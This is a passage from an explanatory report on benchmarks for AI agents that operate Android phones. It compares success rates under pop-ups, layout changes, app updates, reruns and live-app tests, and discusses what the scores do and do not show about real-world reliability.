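Interruptions are a more common problem than talking narrators. For *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (2026), Gan, Zhao and colleagues added interruptions to 236 tasks based on AndroidWorld, all of which could still be completed. They tested 16 models and a group of people. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

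| | No interruption | Pop-up or alert | Frozen screen | Thrown into another app or the home screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Think | 69.5% | 60.2% | 55.5% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 43.2% | 42.4% | 26.3% |

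Pop-ups lowered the four stronger models' scores by 9 to 11 points but didn't lower people's scores. Longer reasoning didn't make the models more resistant to interruptions. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B lost an average of 6.1 points across all the kinds of interruption, compared with 5.8 for the ordinary version.

Reinforcement learning that included pop-ups raised GUI-Owl-7B's success rate with them from 43.2% to 54.2%, while the same training without them raised it only to 45.3%. But training that included being thrown out of the app raised its success rate after that disruption only from 26.3% to 29.2%. Gan and colleagues conclude that training with interruptions alone can't solve these longer disruptions. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two models with about 7 billion parameters, though the stronger models in the table also performed poorly after the same disruptions.

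*D-GARA*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), tests how some older models handle interruptions in eight everyday apps, including Amazon, Weibo and Google Maps. Agents often got past a pop-up by pressing Close, so the researchers also tried pop-ups without that option, leaving only a button such as "Install Now". Among tasks each model could complete without interruptions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's success rate fell from 96% to 41% when it couldn't dismiss the pop-up, and AgentCPM-GUI's fell from 82% to 9%. A high score on a pop-up test may therefore show only that an agent can find the close button.

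Crashes can cause errors even after the app is working again. In one D-GARA run, GPT-4o reopened a crashed app, returned to the search page and pressed Search without retyping the search term. Its history recorded the term as already typed. A harness should therefore mark records of earlier input as doubtful after a restart.

Permission requests are different from other interruptions because accepting them isn't always right. In D-GARA's example, a map app closes if the agent denies it access to the phone's location. An agent that accepts everything would do well on such a task, but the owner may not want to share their location, so the agent should ask unless the owner has already decided.

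### The same task on a different-looking phone

Changes to font size, colour theme and screen orientation move and resize the buttons without changing what a task requires. In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on AndroidWorld's tasks under 24 kinds of disturbance, including these. Each model lost between 13 and 36 points overall.

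Changes in appearance caused the largest and most consistent losses, ahead of pop-ups and delayed or dropped taps. Agents often tapped where a button would be in the usual layout, missed, and tried the same spot again. This suggests that models trained to operate phones partly memorise where things are, which works well on a benchmark where every phone looks the same. Dropped taps caused the smallest losses because agents tend to repeat a tap that has no effect.

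*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider range. Seven agent systems lost between 13.8% and 78.6% of their original success when faced with disturbances such as larger text, rotation and incoming calls. But only 35 of the 207 tasks were on phones, so most of this evidence is about websites.

Language and region settings can cause errors that are harder to notice. Mom's party is on 7 December, which a phone shows as 12/7 in the American format and 7/12 in the British one. If an agent types the date in the wrong format, the calendar accepts it as 12 July. AndroidReality includes date formats among its disturbances, but its overall scores don't show their separate effect.

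There is much less evidence about lasting differences in what users see, such as a layout experiment that gives half of them a new home page. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that robustness studies have concentrated on artificial or temporary changes. An agent that works for one customer could fail for another with the same app and the same request, and current benchmarks would probably not detect the failure.

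### When the app updates

*REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) tested agents on real updates to nine Android apps, with five tasks per app. The paper's agent runs a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the device and can reuse steps recorded in earlier runs. Each recorded step identifies an element by its type, label and position.

| Agent on the updated app | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Small model with steps recorded on the old version | 37.6% |
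| Small model with no recorded steps | 47.7% |
| Small model with recorded steps that REBASE repairs | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with no recorded steps | 97.5% |

Agents did worse with recordings made before an app update than with no recordings. In 62% of cases where the update had broken a step, the agent still found something to press, so it carried on and typically noticed the problem three steps later. New dialogs and permission requests lowered performance by 12.7 points, compared with 8.4 points for rearranged screens.

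REBASE repairs the recordings in two ways. When a new version of the app comes out, a server replays the recorded steps on a virtual phone and fixes the ones that fail. The user's phone also checks the screen before and after each step, and asks the server for help if something doesn't match. The phone first sends a short description of what changed in the screen text, which was enough to repair 79% of the failed steps. A screenshot raised that by only about nine percentage points and needed roughly 37 times as much data. Screen text is therefore very useful for finding a button that has moved, even though it often leaves things out.

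The study doesn't show how often updates break recordings, because the researchers picked releases that changed something along a recorded path. But the Gemini result is good evidence that a strong model can handle a redesign if it works from the new screen instead of following old steps.

### Which interfaces survive a redesign

How much a change matters depends on how the agent operates the app:

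| Method | A button moves | A button gets a new label | The app changes a function or how it stores data |
|---|---|---|---|
| App function | No effect | No effect | Old calls may fail |
| Command that edits the app's data | No effect | No effect | May fail or damage data |
| Script with fixed positions | Misses | No effect | Usually no effect |
| Script with fixed element names | Usually works | Fails | Usually no effect |
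| Model that reads each new screen | Usually works | Usually works | Usually no effect |

The table's entries are inferences from how each method works, and REBASE measured only something close to the last two rows. Calling an app function looks safest. It also avoids the date problem, because the agent passes 2026-12-07 whichever format the phone displays. If an update adds a required input, an agent that reads the function's current description can supply it, while a saved call would probably return an error. The worst case is an update that changes what a function does but not its name or description, because the agent has no reason to suspect a change.

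A model that reads each new screen can handle redesigns better than a script that relies on fixed element names. If "Save" becomes "Done", a script looking for "Save" stops, whereas a capable model presses "Done". AndroidReality reports large losses, but it tested smaller open models, which are much weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Screenshot agents will probably tolerate redesigns better as their general ability improves, so this weakness may shrink faster than their slowness.

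A sensible agent would record the steps of common tasks to save time, check each step against the current screen, and read the screen afresh when the two don't match.

### Imitation apps for practice

Agents need practice on realistic apps to learn any of this, but real apps make poor training grounds. 机器之心's *AI手机时代，Mobile Agent最缺是更真实的世界* (2026) lists the reasons: logins expire, security checks appear, adverts and updates change the route through a task, and nobody can easily undo an order or check the app's internal records. *PhoneWorld*, by Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and several universities, replaces the real apps with working imitations. The researchers build each one in four stages:

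1. Software sorts screenshots and recordings from a real app into about 25 to 30 types of page, and counts how often people visit each page and move between them.
2. A model writes a specification for the important pages, including what each button should change.
3. A coding agent writes the Android app, tests it and repairs it. A person does the final check.
4. Software creates tasks from the app's contents, together with checkers that inspect the answer or the app's database.

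The resulting set has 34 apps in 16 categories, with 7,936 training tasks and 120 test tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 94.2% of the test tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 92.5%, so the best models have little room to improve on this test.

PhoneWorld looks more valuable for training. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 36,000 recorded steps in three different mixtures:

| Training steps | PhoneWorld | AndroidWorld |
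|---|---|---|
| All from AndroidWorld | 12.5% | 56.9% |
| 26,000 from AndroidWorld, 10,000 from PhoneWorld | 65.0% | 71.6% |
| All from PhoneWorld | 73.3% | 46.6% |

Replacing some of the AndroidWorld steps improved the AndroidWorld score by nearly 15 points, so the model learned something general from the imitations. Increasing the number of apps from 5 to 34, while keeping the PhoneWorld share at 10,000 steps, also raised success from 46.7% to 65.0% on PhoneWorld and from 61.2% to 71.6% on AndroidWorld.

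The benefit on real phones is less certain. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a smaller agent that split its practice equally between real apps and imitations completed 68 of 150 real-phone tasks, compared with 61 for one that practised only on real apps. The seven-task difference could be due to chance, and success on tasks involving several apps fell slightly. Real phones also remain much harder. Seed 2.0 completed 75.8% of the PhoneWorld test, while Seed 2.0 Pro averaged 44.7% on the real-phone tasks, though the two tests use different tasks as well as different apps.

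Part of the gap may come from what the imitations leave out. In a check of four apps, pages accounting for 97.7% of real visits existed in the imitation, but only 73.0% had working functions. The imitations also start every task from the same saved state, with fixed content and no network. This makes results repeatable but removes most of the unexpected changes that cause agents to make mistakes. Since a coding agent builds the apps from written specifications, it could presumably build versions with moved buttons, new labels or badly timed adverts. Training on many versions of one app might teach a model to look for the Save button instead of relying on its earlier position.

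## How well current models operate phones

Premise 5 is that models can read and operate the screen reliably enough. Whole-task scores are better evidence of this than tests of single skills, such as finding a button or closing a pop-up, because a model can do well on those tests and still ruin a whole task with one mistake at the wrong moment. Whole-task scores rose quickly in 2026, though they depend a lot on the choice of tasks and on the harness around the model.

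### How a benchmark checks a task

AndroidWorld's 116 task templates have blanks, such as an event's title and time, and the software can fill them with different values for each run. The software puts the necessary data on an emulated phone and starts the agent from the home screen. When the agent stops or runs out of steps, a program inspects the phone. For a task like Mom's party, the program can look up the event in the calendar app's database and compare the title, date and time with the request. The agent fails if it fills in the form correctly but doesn't save it.

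Besides the server databases described earlier, Kong and colleagues check the phone's own storage for 74 of the MobileWorld tasks. For others, they match the text of the agent's answer or use a record the app keeps of what happened. Agents get at most 50 steps.

Most published scores cover the 117 screen-only tasks and leave out the 44 that require asking the user and the 40 that involve outside tools.

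### AndroidWorld, from 30.6% to 97.4%

When AndroidWorld came out in May 2024, its creators' agent completed 30.6% of the tasks with GPT-4 Turbo and screen text, while people completed 80.0%. By October 2025, the top score on the benchmark's public leaderboard was 97.4%.

That would put agents well ahead of people, but the human figure is probably too low. In the interruption study by Gan and colleagues, people completed 94.1% of similar tasks without interruptions.

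The highest-scoring entries also divide the work among several parts. One model might plan, another find the button and a third check the result, whereas a single-model system uses one model to read the screen and choose an action. The three best multi-part entries scored between 91.4% and 97.4%, while the best single model, AutoGLM-Mobile, scored 80.2% using both screenshots and screen text.

One of those systems, DroidRun, went from 63.0% to 91.4% in a few weeks of autumn 2025. Such a fast improvement probably came partly from tuning. The tasks are public, so a developer can study the failures and adjust the harness to fix most of them, but those fixes may not help with other apps.

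More recently, Holo4-27B, a model from the AI developer H Company, reached 85.1% in September 2026 at about 8 cents per task. LLM Reference's *AndroidWorld* page lists the score, which is an average of two to four runs in the company's own harness.

### What happens when someone else runs the test

Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, ran many of these agents again on AndroidWorld. Four of them also have scores from their developers:

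| System | Type | Developer's score | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | Single model | 66.4% | 61.0% |
| MAI-UI-8B | Single model | 70.7% | 51.7% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 (32B) | Multi-part | 73.3% | 65.5% |
| FinalRun | Multi-part | 76.7% | 71.6% |

All four scored lower in the rerun than their developers reported, but the developers aren't responsible for all of the difference. FinalRun's developers used GPT-5, whereas the rerun used Gemini Flash 3.0. Gu and colleagues got 68.1% when they tested MAI-UI-8B for their command-line study, so its 51.7% in the rerun probably has more to do with the new setup than with an inflated original score. It seems fair to expect a drop of five to eight points.

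Identical runs can give different results. Lim and colleagues ran six models four times each with the same settings. Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 51.7% and 56.9%, although two other models each completed the same number of tasks every time. Scores may vary because, for example, a screenshot catches an animation halfway through or the list of recent apps is in a different order. If two agents have been run only once each, a three-point lead is weak evidence that one is better.

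The harness can matter more than all of this. On 104 of the tasks, Gemini Flash 3.0 completed 48 by itself and 83 inside MobileRun, a multi-part system. Part of the gap may come from the prompt, because Gemini Flash used one written for Qwen3-VL when it worked alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the same prompt when it scored 65.5% on the full benchmark, so that score may also be too low.

Some papers also report the share of tasks that an agent completes at least once in three attempts. *The Next Screenshot Knows* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 60.3% for one attempt and 75.0% for three. If each attempt had an independent 60.3% chance on every task, three attempts would give

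$$1 - (1 - 0.603)^3 \approx 0.94$$

The real figure is much lower, so the model must fail some tasks repeatedly. For someone ordering noodles, the one-attempt score is still the relevant one, because the model might also have ordered something in the two failed attempts.

### MobileWorld in 2026

When the MobileWorld benchmark came out in December 2025, it was much harder for agents than AndroidWorld. GUI-Owl-7B scored 66.3% on AndroidWorld but 4.5% on MobileWorld. The best multi-part system completed 51.7% of MobileWorld's tasks.

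Early in 2026, the MobileWorld team ran five general models from screenshots alone, without a second model to find the buttons. The last two columns give later results for a newer model from each developer:

| Model | Screen-only tasks | Tasks that require asking | Newer model | Screen-only tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 63.2% | 61.4% | Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.3% | 29.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.1% |
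| Kimi K2.5 | 49.6% | 51.2% | Kimi K3 | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.8% | 38.6% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 42.7% | 54.4% | Qwen 3.7 Plus | 62.3% |

The first column of scores corresponds to 74, 60, 58, 56 and 50 successes out of 117, so it covers the screen-only tasks, not the whole benchmark. The scores for asking are mostly consistent with a total of 44 tasks, though Kimi's 51.2% fits 22 out of 43 better.

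In some tasks, the request is missing a detail that the agent has to ask for. GPT-4.1 simulates the user and has that detail in its instructions. For example, if someone said "add Mom's party to my calendar" without giving a time, a good agent would ask for one instead of picking 6 PM.

Gemini 3 Pro came second on the ordinary tasks and last on those that required asking the user, while Qwen3.5 went from last to second. The scores show that skill at operating a phone doesn't guarantee good judgement about when to ask, and an assistant that guesses instead could cause a lot of trouble. However, they don't separate agents that never asked from those that asked and then failed for another reason.

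Kimi K3's score comes from *Trace2World*. The other newer scores come from the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (July 2026), by Alibaba's MAI-UI team. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.1% in that report. The highest score with 50 steps was 82.1%, by Alibaba's Qwen-UI-Agent, a 27-billion-parameter model trained to operate screens. With 100 steps, it reached 85.5%.

Alibaba also created MobileWorld, so its team knows especially well what the benchmark tests. That is a reason for some caution about Qwen-UI-Agent's nine-point lead over Seed 2.1 Pro, but it doesn't explain why models from ByteDance, Moonshot and Anthropic also improved so much.

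A good harness still helps. According to Midscene's *MobileWorld Benchmark Report*, the Midscene automation tool completed 92 of the 117 tasks (78.6%) in July with a Gemini 3 model, compared with 58.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The comparison is rough because the two may have used different versions of Gemini.

The July comparison doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading general models by December. Given how much each developer's scores rose over the year, these models may well do better than the ones in the table.

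An agent with an 82.1% success rate that handled five tasks of this difficulty a day would fail nearly one of them. That's good enough for tasks the user can check at a glance, but not for those the agent does unattended. *MobiFlow* (2026), a benchmark developed mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, puts the usual requirement for real deployment above 95%.

### Carrying on after a mistake

A score from a clean start also doesn't show how well an agent recovers from mistakes. Lim and colleagues took 312 agent mistakes from recorded runs, restored the phone to a point just before or just after each one, and let another agent continue. The new agent received the earlier steps as if they were its own, with no warning that anything had gone wrong.

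| Agent | From the start | From just before the mistake | From just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun with Gemini Flash 3.0 | 79.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.7% | 58.3% | 61.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 62.5% | 49.7% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 56.7% | 40.4% | 27.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B score almost the same when they start a task from the beginning, but 14 points apart when they have to continue after a mistake. Most of GUI-Owl-1.5-8B's drop already appears when it takes over another agent's run before the mistake. This matters in practice because people will often hand over tasks they have half finished.

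Lim and colleagues conclude that models trained specially for screens are generally better at recovering than general models. Their results support this when the models are of similar size, but the two Gemini models in the table recover better than either GUI-Owl model.

Recovery also depends on the type of mistake. The next agent can often just redo a badly executed step, because the plan is still sound. If the whole plan is wrong, the agent first has to recognise that.

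A harness can prompt an agent to look for such problems. In *AndroidReality*, Liu and colleagues had GUI-Owl-7B answer four questions before each action: whether it was stuck, whether its last action had worked, whether something was in the way, and whether it was still on the right task. Failures on the ordinary AndroidWorld tasks fell from 44 to 35 without extra training, though the questions require another model call at every step.

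### VenusBench-Mobile

Researchers at Tsinghua University and Ant Group thought existing tests were too easy because designers usually pick some apps and then write tasks around what those apps can do. Their benchmark, *VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026), starts from what users might want, including vague or impossible requests. It has 149 tasks in 27 open-source Android apps. Programs check the final state where they can, and a multimodal model judges results that are visual or depend on meaning.

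They tested ten agents. The percentages below imply the number of tasks in each category, and those numbers add up to 149:

| Category | Tasks | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with an app's functions | 22 | 27.7% | 54.6% |
| Conflicting or impossible requests | 22 | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Vague instructions | 16 | 28.2% | 56.3% |
| Several rounds of conversation | 10 | 4.0% | 20.0% |
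| Awareness of a changing screen | 10 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| Visual editing | 9 | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| Difficult browsing within apps | 34 | 14.4% | 41.2% |
| Interruptions and other noise | 16 | 33.2% | 75.0% |
| Hard-to-find information | 10 | 19.0% | 50.0% |
| **All** | **149** | **16.4%** | **36.9%** |

Awareness of a changing screen was the hardest category. Its 2.0% success rate is two successes in a hundred attempts, both by Ant Group's own UI-Venus models. Interruptions were the easiest on average, which is a little surprising because pop-ups cause so much trouble in other tests.

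Failures on conflicting requests are more worrying than their share of the benchmark suggests, because an agent that carries on with an impossible request may change something the user didn't want changed. An agent that can't edit a picture is less useful, but it doesn't create that risk.

Gong and colleagues also made 80 task variants to test stability. Judging by the scores, there were 20 original tasks with four variants each: one in Chinese, one in dark mode, one on a tablet, and one with another change. An agent passed the stability test on a task only if it completed the original and all four variants.

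| Agent | All 149 tasks | 20 tasks, original setting | The same 20, all five settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B | 36.9% | 35% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 with UI-Venus-72B | 26.9% | 40% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.8% | – | – |
| Seed 2.0 | 18.1% | – | – |
| UI-Venus-72B | 15.4% | 15% | 0% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3 with GUI-Owl-7B | 12.1% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 8.7% | 10% | 0% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 8.1% | 15% | 5% |
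| GUI-Owl-7B | 6.7% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.7% | 10% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the general model decides what to do and UI-Venus finds the position on the screen. The best of these agents completed 7 of the 20 tasks in the original setting, but only 3 in all five settings. GPT-5.1's agent fell from 8 tasks to 3 with the change to Chinese alone. Some inconsistency would appear even if the setting stayed the same, since identical runs can differ by several points. With only 20 tasks, each task is worth five points.

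To find out why agents fail, Gong and colleagues labelled every task with the skills it requires: perception, understanding, decision, action and memory, each with four levels of difficulty. The better models clearly outperform the weaker ones at the two lower levels, but performance in perception and decision collapses at the two higher levels. Memory limits the performance of every model.

Labeling tasks by the skills they need is more useful than a single score, because two agents that both get 6.7% may need different improvements. But most tasks need several skills at once, so the labels can indicate likely causes of failure but not prove them. For example, an agent could fail a task with a high memory rating because it misread the screen.

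Running GUI-Owl-7B inside Mobile-Agent-v3, a multi-part system, raised the model's score from 6.7% to 12.1% but tripled the text generated at each step.

The 36.9% total is not a reliable measure of the current state of the art, because these models are now several versions old. The comparison between benchmarks is more reliable. Kimi K2.5 completed 49.6% of MobileWorld's screen-only tasks but 24.8% of these tasks, and GUI-Owl-7B fell from more than 60% on AndroidWorld to 6.7%. A high score on one set of tasks can therefore be a poor predictor of performance on another.

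### Why the scores may not carry over to daily use

AndroidWorld, MobileWorld and VenusBench-Mobile all run on emulated phones, mostly with open-source apps that software can reset and inspect. The tests therefore include hardly any real logins, security checks or payments.

Imitations of commercial apps only partly solve this. *Trace2World* gives an example from Meituan's app, where tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation without yet changing the setting. In an imitation the researchers built for comparison, the same tap turned quick pay off immediately. An agent that stopped after this tap would pass a test of the final setting in the imitation but fail it in the real app.

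*MobiFlow* tests agents on recordings of real commercial apps. People carry out each task in several ways while a tool saves the screens and actions. Software then merges matching screens into one map, and the agent moves around the map as if it were using the app. Seven recordings covered all the valid routes for posting a comment on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and building the map took less than ten minutes.

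This is practical because very little of each screen matters to any one task. In the thirty popular apps that the researchers examined, a screen had an average of 55.8 interactive elements, of which about 1.7 were relevant. The number of routes five steps deep would be roughly

$$55.8^5 \approx 540{,}000{,}000 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1.7^5 \approx 14$$

depending on whether the map covers everything or only the task.

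*MobiFlow* has 240 tasks in 20 apps. Of three models that are now old, UI-TARS-1.5 completed 60.4% of the ordinary tasks, GPT-5 completed 49.7% and Claude Opus 4.1 completed 43.6%. UI-TARS-1.5, a small model trained for screen work, took 1.75 seconds per action, while GPT-5 took 55 seconds. When the instructions specified how to do the task, GPT-5 completed 59.3% and UI-TARS-1.5 completed 50.0%.

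Mistakes also do less harm in a recorded app. A wrong tap may leave the screen unchanged or lead to a blank page, whereas in the live app it could cancel an order. However, an agent gets no credit for finding a valid route that nobody recorded.

### Live apps on real phones

The nearest thing to everyday use is a test on real phones with real accounts. Alibaba's MobileWorld-Real has 409 tasks in 104 apps used in China. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* also includes results for AndroidDaily, a separate set of common errands on real phones:

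| Model | MobileWorld-Real | AndroidDaily |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent (27B) | 92.2% | 97.5% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 88.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 72.7% | 79.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.6% | 67.6% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 32.4% | 60.9% |

These are the most encouraging results for premise 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.2% on the real phones and 58.1% on MobileWorld's emulated ones. If live apps were simply harder, one would expect the lower score on the real phones. However, the two tests used different tasks and judged them differently.

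Because a program can't inspect these apps' servers, five AI judges examine the screenshots and actions from each run, and the majority decides whether it passed, failed or hit an environment error. Their verdicts matched those of human experts on 92.8% of 666 runs. Given the 7.2% disagreement, Qwen-UI-Agent's 3.5-point lead over Seed 2.1 Pro isn't very firm.

A bigger problem is that the success rate leaves out runs with environment errors, such as CAPTCHAs, expired logins and network failures. That's fair for comparing models, but the user's request still fails. If such errors spoiled 10% of runs, a score of 92.2% would mean that about 83% of requests succeeded. According to vivo AI Lab, these errors cause most failures in real use.

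The AndroidDaily scores also warrant some caution. *AndroidDaily* (2026) itself, published in May, reports 62.0% for the strongest model it tested. By July, reported scores had risen to more than 90%. Newer models could explain part of the increase, but so could different tasks or judges.

*UINavBench*, an earlier Apple test on real iPhones by Agrawal, Schoop and colleagues, produced much lower scores. The best agent completed 40% of its 116 tasks, which covered 36 apps, including Amazon, Spotify and TikTok. Most of the agents used GPT-4o to plan, so the score mainly shows how much agents have improved since then.

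Apple's design still shows what a careful test on live apps has to leave out. Agrawal and colleagues excluded tasks that involve payment, a camera or another physical device. They silenced many notifications to make runs repeatable, and afterwards undid changes such as following a podcast. They also worried that playing the same song thousands of times would make it look more popular than it was.

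They judged success by what appeared on the screen, using fixed rules and a vision model. These checks can miss an error on the server, but few tasks could fail that way because payments were excluded.

MobileWorld-Real also avoids tasks that depend on a particular bank card or an earlier order. The tests on live apps therefore mainly cover searching, comparing and filling carts, with very little on paying, returning something or changing an existing booking.

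### One reporter's errands on a Pixel 10

Google's automation also leaves payment to the user. Karandeep Singh, a reporter at Android Authority, tried it in India after it reached the Pixel 10 in November 2026. *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) describes one person's experience with a few tasks, all in apps on Google's approved list.

He first asked Gemini to find rides to the airport on Uber and tell him if the prices were unusually high. It opened the app, went through the options as he would have done, and reported the price of each type of car and that there was no surge pricing. He then had it add groceries to a cart in Blinkit and repeat a Zomato coffee order from a few weeks earlier. Both tasks worked after some back-and-forth.

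Singh was delighted with the feature, though he admits that he sat and watched Gemini work instead of using the time for something else. He had to give permission separately for each app, and he couldn't find the setting that, according to Google's help page, turns the feature on.

Singh also found screen automation less frustrating than connectors, which let Gemini use some other companies' services without their screens and should in theory work more smoothly. A service may offer only a few actions through its connector, while on the screen Gemini could use the same buttons he did.
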